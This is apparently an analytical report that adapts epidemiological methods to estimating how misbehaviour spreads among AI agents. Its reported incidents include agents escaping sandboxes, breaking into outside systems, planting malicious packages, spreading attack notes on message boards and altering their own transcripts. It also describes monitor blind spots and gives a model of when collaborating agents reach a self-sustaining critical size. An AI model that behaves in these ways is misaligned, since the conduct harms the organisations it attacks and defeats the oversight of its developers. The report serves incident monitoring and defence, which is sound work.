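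An analyst also cannot assume that a safeguard misses cases at random. Another of Anthropic's monitors reviews a model's reasoning after the fact, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. If agents on a shared channel passed that reasoning to one another, the monitor might miss the whole chain.

An R estimated from Anthropic's runs would describe agents with no filters and almost no contact with one another. Agents in ordinary use have the filters, which lower R, but may also have much more contact, which would raise it. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

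## Correct for incidents that were missed or only partly traced

The calculations so far assume that the list of chains is complete, but no list of AI incidents is complete. Small chains are the easiest to overlook, so missing whole chains usually makes the estimate of R too high, while missing some of the cases within a chain usually makes it too low.

### Large chains are easier to find

Suppose that agents start 1,000 chains, of which 900 are isolated cases and 100 have ten cases each. The true R is 1 − 1,000/1,900, or 0.47. A monitor detects 1% of cases at random, and investigators trace the full chain of each detected case. On average they find nine of the isolated cases and between nine and ten of the larger chains. The chains they find average 5.6 cases, so the formula 1 − n/C gives an R of 0.82.

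If the monitor detects each case independently with probability p, it misses a chain of j cases only if it misses every case, so it detects the chain with probability 1 − (1 − p)^j. When p is small, this is roughly p × j, so a chain of ten cases is almost ten times as likely as an isolated case to get onto the list.

When a chain's chance of discovery is proportional to its size, the average size on the list is the average of j² divided by the average of j. If cases share transmission evenly, chain sizes have a mean of 1/(1 − R) and a variance of R/(1 − R)³, which makes the average of j² equal to 1/(1 − R)³. The average size on the list is then 1/(1 − R)², and the usual formula gives

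apparent R = 1 − (1 − R)²

A true R of 0.5 therefore looks like 0.75. Uneven transmission makes the error worse because it multiplies the average size on the list by a further factor of 1 + R²/k.

| True R | Apparent R, even transmission | Apparent R, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.995 |

Conversely, an apparent R of 0.99 could come from a true R of 0.90 with even transmission, or of 0.74 with k at 0.1.

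*Using Routine Surveillance Data to Estimate the Epidemic Potential of Emerging Zoonoses* (Cauchemez, Epperson and colleagues, 2013) gives an example where R is 0.7, k is 0.5 and each case has a 1% chance of being detected. The average cluster has 3.3 cases, but the average cluster that health services detect has 18.3. Estimating R from the average size of detected clusters alone would give 0.95.

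An analyst who knows p can correct for this by multiplying the probability of each chain size j by 1 − (1 − p)^j and rescaling so that the results add up to one. Usually p is unknown. Cauchemez and colleagues avoid needing it by looking only at the first case that routine surveillance detects in each cluster and checking whether that person caught the virus from an animal or from another person. When detection is rare, the share who caught it from another person is an estimate of R.

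The method works because two effects of chain size cancel out. A chain of ten cases is about ten times as likely to be detected as an isolated case, but the first case detected has a one-in-ten chance of being the introduction.

In 2011, American health officials investigated six clusters of a new variant of swine influenza. In three of them, the first detected case had caught the virus from pigs, so the estimate of R was 0.5. The same was true of 17 out of 21 clusters of other swine variants, which gave an estimate of about 0.2. With only six clusters, the interval for the new variant was wide. It started at about 0.2, and its upper end ranged from 0.8 to above one, depending on the assumed detection rate and k. If surveillance detects a large share of all cases, the first one it detects is more often the introduction, because introductions come first, and the method then gives only a lower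 bound on R.

A developer could use this method without reconstructing any chain in full. Suppose a monitor flags a small random share of misbehaving sessions, leading to 40 separate investigations. If ten of them begin with a session that had acted on an earlier session's output, R is about 0.25. But the monitor must flag each session regardless of what other sessions are doing. AISI discovered its incident through unusual traffic, which is a sign of a lot of activity at once. Cauchemez and colleagues warn that their method would need changes for surveillance that looks for clusters.

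### Chains with missing links

Now suppose that nobody traces the chains and each case is listed independently with probability p. A transmission is visible only if both the source and the new case are listed. If the analyst counts every case without a listed source as an introduction, the estimate shrinks to p × R. With half the cases missing, an R of 0.8 would be estimated as 0.4. Unfinished chains also lower the estimate.

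Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith simulated routine surveillance combined with follow-up investigations. When routine surveillance missed many cases, the estimate of R was too low if follow-up was weak and too high if follow-up was thorough. The estimates stayed fairly accurate as long as investigators observed at least 80% of cases. Imperfect observation also tended to make transmission look more even across cases than it was, because isolated cases were missing from the data. For AI incidents, overestimating how even transmission is would make a record of contained chains look like stronger evidence against an R above one than it is.

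Cases with a missing source can also help an analyst estimate how much of the outbreak is missing. *Measuring the unknown* (Jarvis, Gimma and colleagues, 2022) describes a method developed for the 2018 to 2020 Ebola outbreak in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, where insecurity made surveillance difficult. Investigators estimate ascertainment by taking the cases with a single identified likely source and calculating the share whose source is already on the case list.

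For example, suppose a developer has 100 misbehaving sessions on its list, and the transcripts show that 60 of them acted on something another session had written. That other session is on the list in 45 cases and missing from it in 15. Ascertainment is then about 45/60, or 75%. Counting the 15 as introductions would give an R of 0.45. Counting them as transmissions from unlisted sources gives 0.60, which equals 0.45/0.75.

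In simulated outbreaks with 10 to 99 reported cases, more than 80% of ascertainment estimates were within ten percentage points of the true value. The method would probably be less accurate for AI agents. It leaves out cases with several possible sources, and on a shared message board that could be nearly all of them. It also assumes that listed and unlisted sources cause equally many new cases, although an agent that directs hundreds of others is much easier to notice than one that influenced a single session. Finally, it can't detect unnoticed isolated cases, because no other case leads back to them.

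METR ran a related check on the main message board in the Hugging Face incident. It drew 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one, and concluded that the agents in its data produced well over 95% of the board's activity. This measures coverage of messages, so the share of agents missing could be larger if they wrote little. Most of the transcripts also lacked some of the agent's activity, and an unknown share ended early. A few missing agents hardly change the estimate of R for a chain of 1,200. Missing passages are a bigger problem because one may cover the moment when an agent first read another's message, which would make a transmission look like an introduction.

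Some corrections assume that cases go missing at random. *A graph-based evidence synthesis approach to detecting outbreak clusters*, a study of rabies in dogs, makes this assumption when it adjusts the likelihood of each cluster size. Tran-Kiem and Bedford estimated R for MERS twice, once assuming that health services had detected every infection and once assuming that they had detected half. Repeating any estimate for AI agents under several detection rates would be sensible, but it doesn't help if one monitor misses every session in a chain for the same reason.

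### Anthropic's searches

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time before the July incidents came to light, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and by the next day had identified three incidents. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed. Without OpenAI's disclosure, all three incidents might still be unknown.

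The first search relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident, which had gone undetected since January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to security. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or worse severity.

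This is good evidence that Anthropic's records don't contain dozens of obvious incidents of the same kind, but weaker than the size of the search suggests. A search with a 50% chance of recognising each incident would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four in advance, so finding them again wasn't a blind test.

Whether an incident is counted also depends on its severity. Anthropic reports that models in its internal evaluations used various sandbox misconfigurations without compromising any outside system. Some of these sessions would count as cases under a broad definition, but they are not among the four incidents.

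The biggest gap for estimating R is that Anthropic searched for escapes, not transmission. A session can copy a forbidden shortcut from another session's files without using the internet, so the first scan might miss it. Swine influenza surveillance had a similar problem in the summer of 2012, when American health officials asked doctors to test patients who had recently been near pigs. This would have found a larger share of introductions than of transmissions and made R look too low, so Cauchemez and colleagues did not use that year's data.

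### Estimating what every search missed

Capture-recapture began as a way of counting wild animals. Ecologists catch some, mark them and release them, and then see how many of a second catch carry the mark. If most of them do, the first catch probably included most of the population. Epidemiologists do the same with two lists of patients. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses Chapman's formula:

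estimated total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases on the two lists and m is the number on both. If one team finds 12 incidents in a developer's transcripts, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 19.4. The teams have found 16 different incidents between them, so about three remain undetected.

Anthropic's first search found three incidents, and its last found the same three plus one more. The formula gives an estimate of four incidents in total and none missed. But it estimates that none were missed whenever one list includes everything on the other, and the usual margin of error is then zero, which is absurd for so few incidents.

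*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* gives four conditions for a valid estimate: the population must be closed, cases must be matchable between the lists, the lists must be independent, and every case must have the same chance of appearing on each list. Anthropic's searches weren't independent, because both looked for internet access and relied on AI to read transcripts. If one search missed an incident because an agent had explained its actions persuasively, the other could easily miss it too. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that this kind of dependence makes the estimated total too low, and recommends using at least three sources. For AI incidents, network logs or reports from the organisations that agents attacked would make a better third source than another AI reading the same transcripts.

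Another solution is to make one of the searches a random sample. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) requires investigators to choose the sample independently of the other search, and to test nearly everyone in it with an accurate test. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) points out that the other search then doesn't have to be representative at all. This suits a developer because it already has a complete list of its own transcripts to sample from.

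Serious incidents are rare, so a random sample can miss them all. If investigators closely read 10,000 random transcripts and found no incidents, there could still be up to about 144,000 among the 481 million, at 95% confidence. Random samples are therefore better suited to common behaviour, such as reading an unsanctioned message board. For rare incidents, a developer could sample security tests much more heavily than other work, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

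### Tens of thousands of unclassified episodes

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on unnamed sources, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour by AI models, and that the total could grow much larger. If so, the public list of chains is a tiny fraction of what has happened.

R can't be estimated from the total alone, as with the two regions that each recorded 100 cases. With 30,000 cases, R would be zero if all of them were isolated and 0.999 if they came from 30 chains of 1,000. The count also combines very different behaviour, including sandbox escapes, message boards, hijacked websites and attempts to get round monitors, and includes both failures and successes.

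Some of the episodes come from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the total depends partly on how much testing the companies do. Mills gives an example from Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of test runs that it could complete only by escaping. Another 100,000 such runs would add about 1,500 episodes to the total without any change in the model.

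The figure is still a reason to be cautious about the public list, which probably over-represents severe incidents because companies disclose those first. Adding 30,000 isolated cases to the earlier calculation that pooled OpenAI's main board with Anthropic's seven runs would reduce the estimate of R from 0.99 to 0.04. But if the undisclosed episodes include other busy message boards, the estimate could stay close to one. Someone has to classify the episodes before we can use them to estimate R, and a random sample of a few hundred would be a good start.

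### Cases that alter their own records

AI agents can sometimes change the records that investigators later rely on. METR estimates that agents altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined from the Hugging Face incident, though only on a small scale. Contact tracers don't face this problem with infections, although patients may forget or lie about whom they met.

Random gaps in the logs can be corrected, but deliberate gaps may be concentrated where they bias the estimates most. If agents that recruit others are more likely to hide what they did, the missing evidence will mostly be evidence of transmission, and the analysis will underestimate both R and how much transmission varies between agents. The best protection is a second copy of the log that the agents can't change. Without one, an analyst should compare transcripts with other systems' records and estimate R with and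 without the doubtful sessions.

METR investigated using AI agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and once failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR noticed no deliberate lying, but isn't confident it would have noticed any. People should therefore check a random sample of the AI's classifications, including sessions it judged harmless.

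### What an incident record needs

Many of these corrections would be unnecessary, or much easier, if developers recorded a few facts about every incident. Existing warning schemes have a different purpose. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes one for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. It has seven indicators, such as deception, self-preserving behaviour and unauthorised acquisition of resources. Its warning levels run from 0, when nobody has observed any indicator, to 5, when control mechanisms have fundamentally failed.

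| Field | What to record | Nearest equivalent in IST's indicators and levels |
|---|---|---|
| Runs at risk | All sessions with the same model, task and access, including those in which nothing happened | None; the levels depend on incidents, not on rates |
| Exposure | Which sessions could read another's output, which did, and when | None |
| Joining | Which exposed sessions took part and which didn't | Partial: coordination with other AI systems can count as manipulation |
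| Ending | When each case ended, and whether by itself, through a routine safeguard or through emergency action | Partial: level 5 covers failed corrective measures |
| Discovery | Which case came to light first, how, and which others investigators found by following it up | Partial: the levels distinguish research from production |

The estimated rate of unauthorised access depends heavily on which runs are counted as at risk. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search led to unauthorised access, or about one in 23,500. Dividing all seven known runs by the 481 million transcripts in the last search gives one in 69 million. The first figure is much closer to what a developer needs, because most of the 481 million sessions never had an opportunity to gain such access. Even that figure is probably too low for the tests in which the access occurred, which all came from one partner with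 misconfigured environments.

IST's scheme is useful for telling policymakers what kinds of behaviour have appeared and how serious they are, but it can't replace the record of exposure. If agents in 20 commercial deployments all started hiding their errors, this could be level 3, which covers multiple production incidents with consistent patterns across different deployments. The level would be the same whether each agent had started independently or the behaviour had spread from one agent to the other 19.

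## Tell a rising reproduction number from a rising number of introductions

Suppose a developer finds 20 misbehaving sessions one year and 100 the next, after searching equally hard both times. As long as R is below one,

expected cases = introductions × 1/(1 − R)

so either more agents started the behaviour on their own, or each case influenced more agents, or both. The table shows two ways to get from 20 cases to 100.

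| | Year 1 | Year 2 if R stays the same | Year 2 if R rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductions | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| Mean chain size | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Cases | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The totals are the same, as they were for the two regions that each recorded 100 cases, but an R of 0.8 is much closer to the threshold.

Chain sizes can distinguish the two explanations, but the ten chains in Year 1 are too few to do so reliably. Even if all cases are equally likely to cause new ones, the rise in R from 0.5 to 0.8 is only about 1.7 times its standard error, below the usual threshold for significance. Unlimited data from Year 2 would raise that ratio only to 1.9, because most of the uncertainty comes from Year 1. A developer therefore needs to record chains carefully before it has any reason to think R is changing.

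### Comparing one period with another

The most direct method is to estimate R separately for successive periods and test whether chance could explain the difference. In *Detecting Differential Transmissibilities That Affect the Size of Self-Limited Outbreaks*, Blumberg, Funk and Pulliam did this for MERS in the Arabian Peninsula. Before June 2013 there were 81 cases in 21 chains, which gives an R of 0.74. From then until early August there were 28 cases in 19 chains, which gives an R of 0.32. Health authorities had tightened infection control, so a fall was plausible.

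They fitted six models, which differed in whether R and k could change between the periods. In the best-fitting model, R fell from 0.7 to 0.3. But a model in which R stayed at 0.7 and transmission became much more uneven fitted almost as well, because either change would produce a list made up mostly of isolated cases. They concluded that the evidence was too weak to say R had fallen.

They also point out that the data began with a large outbreak, which probably inflated the early estimate of R. The public record of AI incidents has the same problem. Developers began searching in earnest after the attack on Hugging Face, so a comparison of July 2026 with the following months would probably show R falling whether or not it did.

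Fitting two groups together can detect a significant difference in R even when their separately estimated intervals overlap. It did so for measles in the United States and Canada, though the result depends heavily on Canada's one large outbreak.

This method needs many chains. Blumberg, Funk and Pulliam calculated that 200 new clusters would give a 70% chance of detecting a rise in R from 0.3 to 0.5, using 1980s monkeypox data as the baseline. A developer that recorded ten chains a year would need 20 years to collect that many.

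Frequent testing also makes false alarms more likely. At the usual 95% standard, one test in 20 shows a change by chance when nothing has changed. An analyst who runs an independent test every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year, so frequent tests need a stricter standard.

### Plotting the distance to the threshold

Mean chain size grows faster and faster as R approaches one, which makes a trend hard to judge by eye. Its reciprocal is easier to read because it equals 1 − R, which reaches zero at the threshold. If the mean sizes in four successive quarters are 2, 2.5, 3.3 and 5, the reciprocals are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, a straight line that would reach zero two quarters later.

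Nuclear engineers use a similar plot when they start a reactor. A neutron source supplies neutrons at a steady rate, and these play the role of introductions. Each one sets off a chain of fissions that dies out while the reactor is subcritical. As the engineers add fuel or withdraw control rods, they plot the reciprocal of the neutron count and estimate where it will reach zero. They can use the total count because the source is steady. AI introductions aren't steady, so an analyst has to divide cases by introductions, which requires knowing which cases were introductions.

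The plot needs as much data as the comparison of periods. With ten introductions a quarter and even transmission, each point has a standard error of about 0.15, so four points exactly on the line above would not show a statistically significant trend. With 100 introductions a quarter, the decline would be clear, but the threshold could still be anywhere from one to about four quarters away.

A more dangerous error is possible once R exceeds one, because extinct chains then get smaller as R rises. If the analyst includes only extinct chains, the plotted value is 0.18 when R is 1.2 and 0.37 when R is 1.5. The line would turn upwards, wrongly suggesting that the danger is receding. The analyst should therefore disregard a reassuring plot if any chain is still growing.

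### Early-warning signals

Early-warning signals are statistics that analysts can calculate from a series of case counts, such as the number of active cases each day, without a list of chains. Most rely on critical slowing down, the tendency of a burst of cases to fade more slowly as R approaches one. If a case stays active for a day on average, a burst shrinks by about 39% a day when R is 0.5, 18% when R is 0.8 and 5% when R is 0.95.

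*Anticipating epidemic transitions with imperfect data* (Brett, O'Dea and colleagues, 2018) lists what the theory predicts for ten such statistics, four of which are in the table below. ζ is the rate of introductions, γ is the rate at which active cases end, and δ is the time between observations. Autocorrelation is the correlation between the numbers of active cases at consecutive observations.

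| Statistic | Predicted value | If only introductions rise | If only R rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (ζ/γ)/(1 − R) | Rises | Rises |
| Variance | (ζ/γ)/(1 − R)² | Rises | Rises |
| Variance divided by mean | 1/(1 − R) | No change | Rises |
| Autocorrelation | e^(−(1 − R)γδ) | No change | Rises |

Growing variance, the best-known warning signal, therefore can't separate the two explanations. In the example of 20 and 100 cases, variance would rise fivefold if only introductions had increased and 12.5-fold if R had risen as well. The variance divided by the mean would stay at 2 in the first situation and rise to 5 in the second. These ratios equal the mean chain sizes, so in principle an analyst could calculate R from them without tracing any chains.

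The theory assumes that introductions occur independently, which is often untrue of AI agents. Suppose no session influences any other, but misconfigured tests always set off nine sessions at once. The variance divided by the mean would again be 5, so the formula would give an R of 0.8 even though the true R is 0.

Autocorrelation doesn't have this weakness, because a batch of unconnected sessions fades at the normal speed. But it also rises when sessions run for longer. Sessions that last five days on average and lead to no others have the same day-to-day autocorrelation, 0.82, as sessions that last one day with R at 0.8. An analyst therefore has to know how long cases stay active before interpreting the autocorrelation.

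O'Dea, Park and Drake (2018), in *Estimating the distance to an epidemic threshold*, use the speed at which fluctuations fade to estimate the distance to the threshold. For many vaccine-preventable diseases, they found that fluctuations in the number of infected people were almost always informative, while those in the number of susceptible people weren't. For AI agents, this suggests monitoring the number of misbehaving sessions rather than the number that could be drawn into misbehaving.

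#### How well the signals have worked

*Theory of early warning signals of disease emergence* (O'Regan and Drake, 2013) tested the signals in simulations. They reliably detected when a disease was approaching elimination, but did barely better than chance at detecting when one was approaching emergence. Few cases occur before a disease emerges, so random variation hides the trend.

In their simulations, large outbreaks also began some time after R passed one. In one model, outbreaks stayed small and sporadic for at least ten years after that point. In *Waiting time to infectious disease emergence*, Dibble, O'Dea and colleagues (2016) conclude that, because of such delays, conditions may have moved well past the threshold by the time an outbreak occurs, so undoing only the most recent change won't be enough to eliminate the disease.

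Brett and colleagues had more success. Seven of the ten statistics they tested performed well under most realistic kinds of reporting error. They simulated a disease with about one introduction a week for 20 years while R rose steadily from zero to one, so they calculated the statistics from roughly a thousand introductions and a very large change in R.

Early warning signals have had some success with real diseases. A trained algorithm in Brett (2020) anticipated the mid-2000s return of mumps in England by four years. *Early warning signals of malaria resurgence in Kericho, Kenya* (Harris, Hay and Drake, 2020) tested the theory on hospital data and found that the signals could have given 6 to 24 months' warning.

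Results for COVID-19 were less encouraging. *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* (Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2022) found that the indicators generally fell before Europe's second wave, when theory predicted a rise. The first wave had not fully settled before conditions changed again. *Early warning signal reliability varies with COVID-19 waves* (O'Brien and Clements, 2021) found that a combination of signals could predict rises in cases across 24 countries, but that it worked better for some waves than for others.

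*The potential of resilience indicators to anticipate infectious disease outbreaks* (Delecroix, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 37 studies. Sensitivity, the share of real transitions that the signals detected, ranged from 3% to 100%. Only one study reported a false-positive rate. When applied to whooping cough, the mumps algorithm detected the resurgence in nearly all of the 37 American states that had one, but also raised an alarm in 30–50% of the 12 states that didn't. The studies of real diseases typically used 10 to 30 years of monthly reports.

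Misclassified cases are another source of error. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals* (Arnold and Ferrari, 2025) simulated measles alongside a similar-looking illness. With a perfect test, the best statistic had about a 70% chance of showing a stronger upward trend for an emerging disease than for a stable one (guessing would give 50%). When the test was 90% accurate and the other illness came in large waves, no statistic did better than 55%.

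An AI classifier that reads transcripts is also an imperfect test. If permitted collaboration between agents comes in waves, as it would when a developer launches a large project, the classifier's mistakes will come in waves too. Arnold and Ferrari required several warnings in a row before raising an alarm. That reduces false alarms from isolated errors, but a wave of errors can last long enough to trigger a false alarm.

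*Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions* (Southall, Brett and colleagues, 2021) explains that the formulas also assume that R changes slowly compared with the time the outbreak takes to settle. AI agents can influence one another within minutes, so their outbreaks may settle quickly. But R may jump on the day a developer releases a new model or connects its agents to a new service, leaving no gradual rise to detect. At present these methods seem most useful for frequent minor misbehaviour that a developer counts every day, and least useful for the rare incidents that cause most concern.

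### MERS had a different R in hospitals

People catch MERS from camels and pass it to one another mainly through close contact. By the summer of 2013, epidemiologists had estimated R from short chains of transmission. *Emergence of MERS-CoV in the Middle East* reports that Breban and colleagues estimated R at 0.60 and 0.69 under two interpretations of the transmission data. In *Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus*, Cauchemez, Fraser and colleagues (2014) analysed the 111 cases known by 8 August 2013 and estimated R at 0.63 (interval 0.47 to 0.85).

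They warned that this figure described clusters in which hospitals had often introduced control measures. To estimate R without those measures, they looked at how many people the first case in each cluster had infected. Before June 2013, most clusters had gone unreported for at least 16 days, so the first patients had usually done most of their transmitting before anyone tried to control the spread. The estimate from these first cases was an R of 0.83 if each round of transmission took seven days and 1.25 if it took twelve. Their overall range for R without controls was 0.8 to 1.3.

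Cauchemez and colleagues also tried to separate introductions from transmission. The number of new clusters was doubling about every 90 days. Either an epidemic was growing in animals and causing more and more introductions, or the virus was already sustaining itself slowly among people. The data fitted both explanations, partly because at least 62% of symptomatic cases had gone undetected.

In May 2015 one infected traveller returned to South Korea and visited several healthcare facilities before doctors diagnosed MERS. According to *Topological dynamics of the 2015 South Korea MERS-CoV spread-on-contact networks*, the outbreak infected 186 people in 16 facilities and killed 39. *Transmission characteristics of MERS and SARS in the healthcare setting* breaks the outbreak down by round of transmission.

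| Source of infection | People infected | New cases per source |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller | 30 | 30 |
| Those 30 people | 124 | 4.1 |
| Those 124 people | 24 | 0.2 |
| Those 24 people | 1 | 0.04 |

All the infections occurred in hospitals. *Exploration of Superspreading Events in 2015 MERS-CoV Outbreak in Korea* describes one patient who infected 78 others while staying in an emergency room.

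A higher R in those hospitals explains this outbreak much better than bad luck with an ordinary R. With Tran-Kiem and Bedford's estimates for MERS, an R of 0.57 and a k of 0.14, only about one introduction in 30,000 would lead to 186 or more cases. Even with an R of 0.70, the top of their interval, only about one in a thousand would.

Other evidence supports this. *The global spread of Middle East respiratory syndrome* collects published estimates of the reproduction number, which range from 0.32 to 1.3 for MERS in general but from 2 to 6.7 for hospital outbreaks, or 7 to 19 in some analyses. *MERS coronavirus* attributes a large 2014 outbreak in Jeddah mostly to spread within hospitals where infection control was missing or had broken down.

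The 2013 estimates were reasonable averages for the cases investigators had seen, but they didn't describe what would happen when an undiagnosed patient sat in a crowded emergency room. R depends on the setting as well as the pathogen, so the average can be well below one while R in one setting is far above it. Even within the Korean hospitals, R was below one by the third round, presumably because staff had begun to isolate patients.

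Smallpox in Europe between 1958 and 1973 followed a similar pattern. Blumberg, Funk and Pulliam estimated that each imported case infected an average of 3.1 people, while each later case, which occurred after health officials had responded, infected an average of 0.8.

### Monkeypox found a different network

When smallpox vaccination ended, people gradually lost the protection it had given them against monkeypox, so R was likely to rise from its early-1980s value of 0.30. Researchers also suspected that changes in land use were bringing people into contact with infected animals more often. Either change could have contributed to the 20-fold rise in reported cases.

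By the identity at the start of this section, an increase in R from 0.30 to 0.55 raises the mean chain size from 1.4 to 2.2, which accounts for only a 1.6-fold rise in cases. Introductions, or the share of cases that health services detected, would have had to increase about 13-fold to explain the rest. To account for the whole rise, R would have had to reach about 0.97, and chains would have averaged nearly 29 cases.

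The survey of 2005 to 2007 found 760 cases. Blumberg, Funk and Pulliam calculated that this was enough for a 95% chance of detecting a rise in the reproduction number to 0.55, assuming that investigators had missed few cases and could tell the clusters apart. But cluster sizes weren't available, so nobody could estimate the reproduction number for those years.

They also used the older data to test whether cases infected by other people transmit more than cases infected by animals. This could happen because people with many contacts are more likely both to catch an infection and to pass it on. They found no sign of a difference in the data from the 1980s, where R was about 0.3 for both groups.

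In 2022 monkeypox spread to more than a hundred countries, mainly through sexual contact among men who have sex with men. Some people in that network had very many partners, whereas the contacts in the Congolese data were mostly within households. The virus also belonged to a different branch, so the contact network wasn't the only difference. But from 2023 a form of the Congolese branch also spread between people in eastern Congo, again partly through sexual contact. We could therefore learn little about either outbreak from the 1980s estimate, even if it was correct for its time.

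### What changes when developers run more agents

The number of AI introductions is the number of runs multiplied by the chance that a run starts the behaviour on its own. R depends on how many other agents a case reaches and how readily they join. Common changes in how developers use agents affect these two quantities differently.

| Change | Effect on introductions | Effect on R |
|---|---|---|
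| More runs of isolated agents | Rise in proportion | None |
| More agents on a shared channel | Rise in proportion | Rises if each case reaches more agents |
| Longer sessions | Probably rise, since each run has more chances to misbehave | Rises if cases stay active for longer |
| A new model | May rise or fall | May rise or fall |

The overall R can also rise when R hasn't changed in any setting. Suppose isolated agents have an R of zero and agents on a shared channel have an R of 0.8. In one year, 90 introductions occur among isolated agents and 10 on the channel, which leads to about 140 cases in total and an overall R of 0.29. The next year, each group has 50 introductions, which leads to about 300 cases and an overall R of 0.67.

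The overall R does rise when more misbehaviour starts in settings where it can spread, as happened when MERS entered hospitals. A developer who saw only the overall figure might look for a fault in the new model instead of restricting the channel through which the misbehaviour spreads. Estimating R separately for each setting avoids this mistake, but leaves fewer chains for each estimate.

#### Behaviour rates in newer models

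Anthropic has measured how often its models misbehave in simulated versions of the 2026 incidents. One scenario was a hacking exercise that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Anthropic counted how many of 150 runs included a severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious software package or breaking into another organisation's system. Another scenario gave models ordinary technical work, such as software or data engineering, that they could finish only by probing or breaking out of a sandbox.

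| Model | Severe action in the hacking exercise | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two columns rank the models differently. Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape its sandbox but took severe action in a third of the hacking runs, more often than the much older Opus 4.6 did. A model's introduction rate therefore depends on the kind of task, so an analyst needs a separate rate for each.

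Anthropic warns against taking the percentages literally. An automated tester tried to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, and nobody knows how often real work creates similar conditions. The newer models also took severe action only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

Mills reported an escape rate of 1.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 15% for Opus 5. This is a tenfold improvement only if the two tests were equally difficult and equally provocative.

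All these rates concern a single agent deciding to misbehave, so they are evidence about the number of introductions, not about R. If the fall from 82% for Mythos 5 to 33% for Mythos 5.1 carried over to real use, ten introductions would become about four. The expected number of cases would also fall by about 60% if R were below one, but the benefit could be much smaller if R were above one. For example, if R were 1.5 for every case, the chance that at least one introduction led to self-sustaining spread would fall only from 99.98% to 97%.

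A third scenario comes closer to measuring transmission. Anthropic built a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face and gave models the chance to find a message board where other agents had left notes on how to carry out the attack. None of the eight models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on tests attacked in 38% of runs.

The zeros are encouraging, but they don't establish that R is low. The margin of error for the 38% suggests that Anthropic ran the scenario about 50 times per model, and zero in 50 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. If one case's notes reached 20 agents and 6% of them joined, R would be 1.2. The real message board had about 1,200 users, so notes there could reach far more than 20. Some models may also never have found the notes, in which case the test is weaker evidence of how they respond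 to other agents.

A better test of a new model would follow Vaid's design and compare agents that work alone with agents that can see another agent's notes. It would then check whether the agents that joined left notes of their own. In Vaid's experiments, the rate was 7% for agents working alone and 94% for agents that could see notes. A developer that measured only the rate for agents working alone could release a model with fewer introductions but a higher R, and the total number of cases might fall at first.

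## Check the assumption that the threshold stays fixed

The estimates so far assume that R is fixed for given conditions, so a chain's five-hundredth case transmits as readily as its first. They also assume that cases are independent and that agents able to start a chain will sometimes try. These assumptions may all be wrong for AI agents, which can pool their work, leave notes for their successors, fail together for the same reason and perhaps wait for a better moment.

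### Larger groups may succeed where small ones fail

Crawley and Tanaka model a population of agents that break into computers and start more agents there. In each round of attempts, suppose that an agent working alone succeeds with probability q, that a success adds κ agents on average, and that a fraction μ of the existing agents stop running. A population of N agents then changes by

change per round = N(κq − μ)

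The population grows if q is above μ/κ and shrinks if q is below it. Gains and losses both scale in proportion to the number of agents, N, so a thousand agents working separately are no closer to takeoff than one.

If the agents collaborate, they make one shared attempt per round, and its chance of success, p(N), takes the place of q. Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each further level of the tree multiplies the work required but resolves only a fixed share of the remaining failures. Their formula is

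p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here N_ref is the size of a group that somebody has tested, p_ref is that group's success rate, and β is the gain from collaboration. Every doubling of the group multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β). Setting p(N) equal to the break-even rate μ/κ, or p_crit, gives the critical size:

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

In their worked example, a laboratory tests 16 agents, which succeed 10% of the time but need a 20% success rate to break even. With β at 0.035, each doubling of the number of agents removes only 2.4% of the remaining failures. The critical size is 16 × (0.90/0.80)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents.

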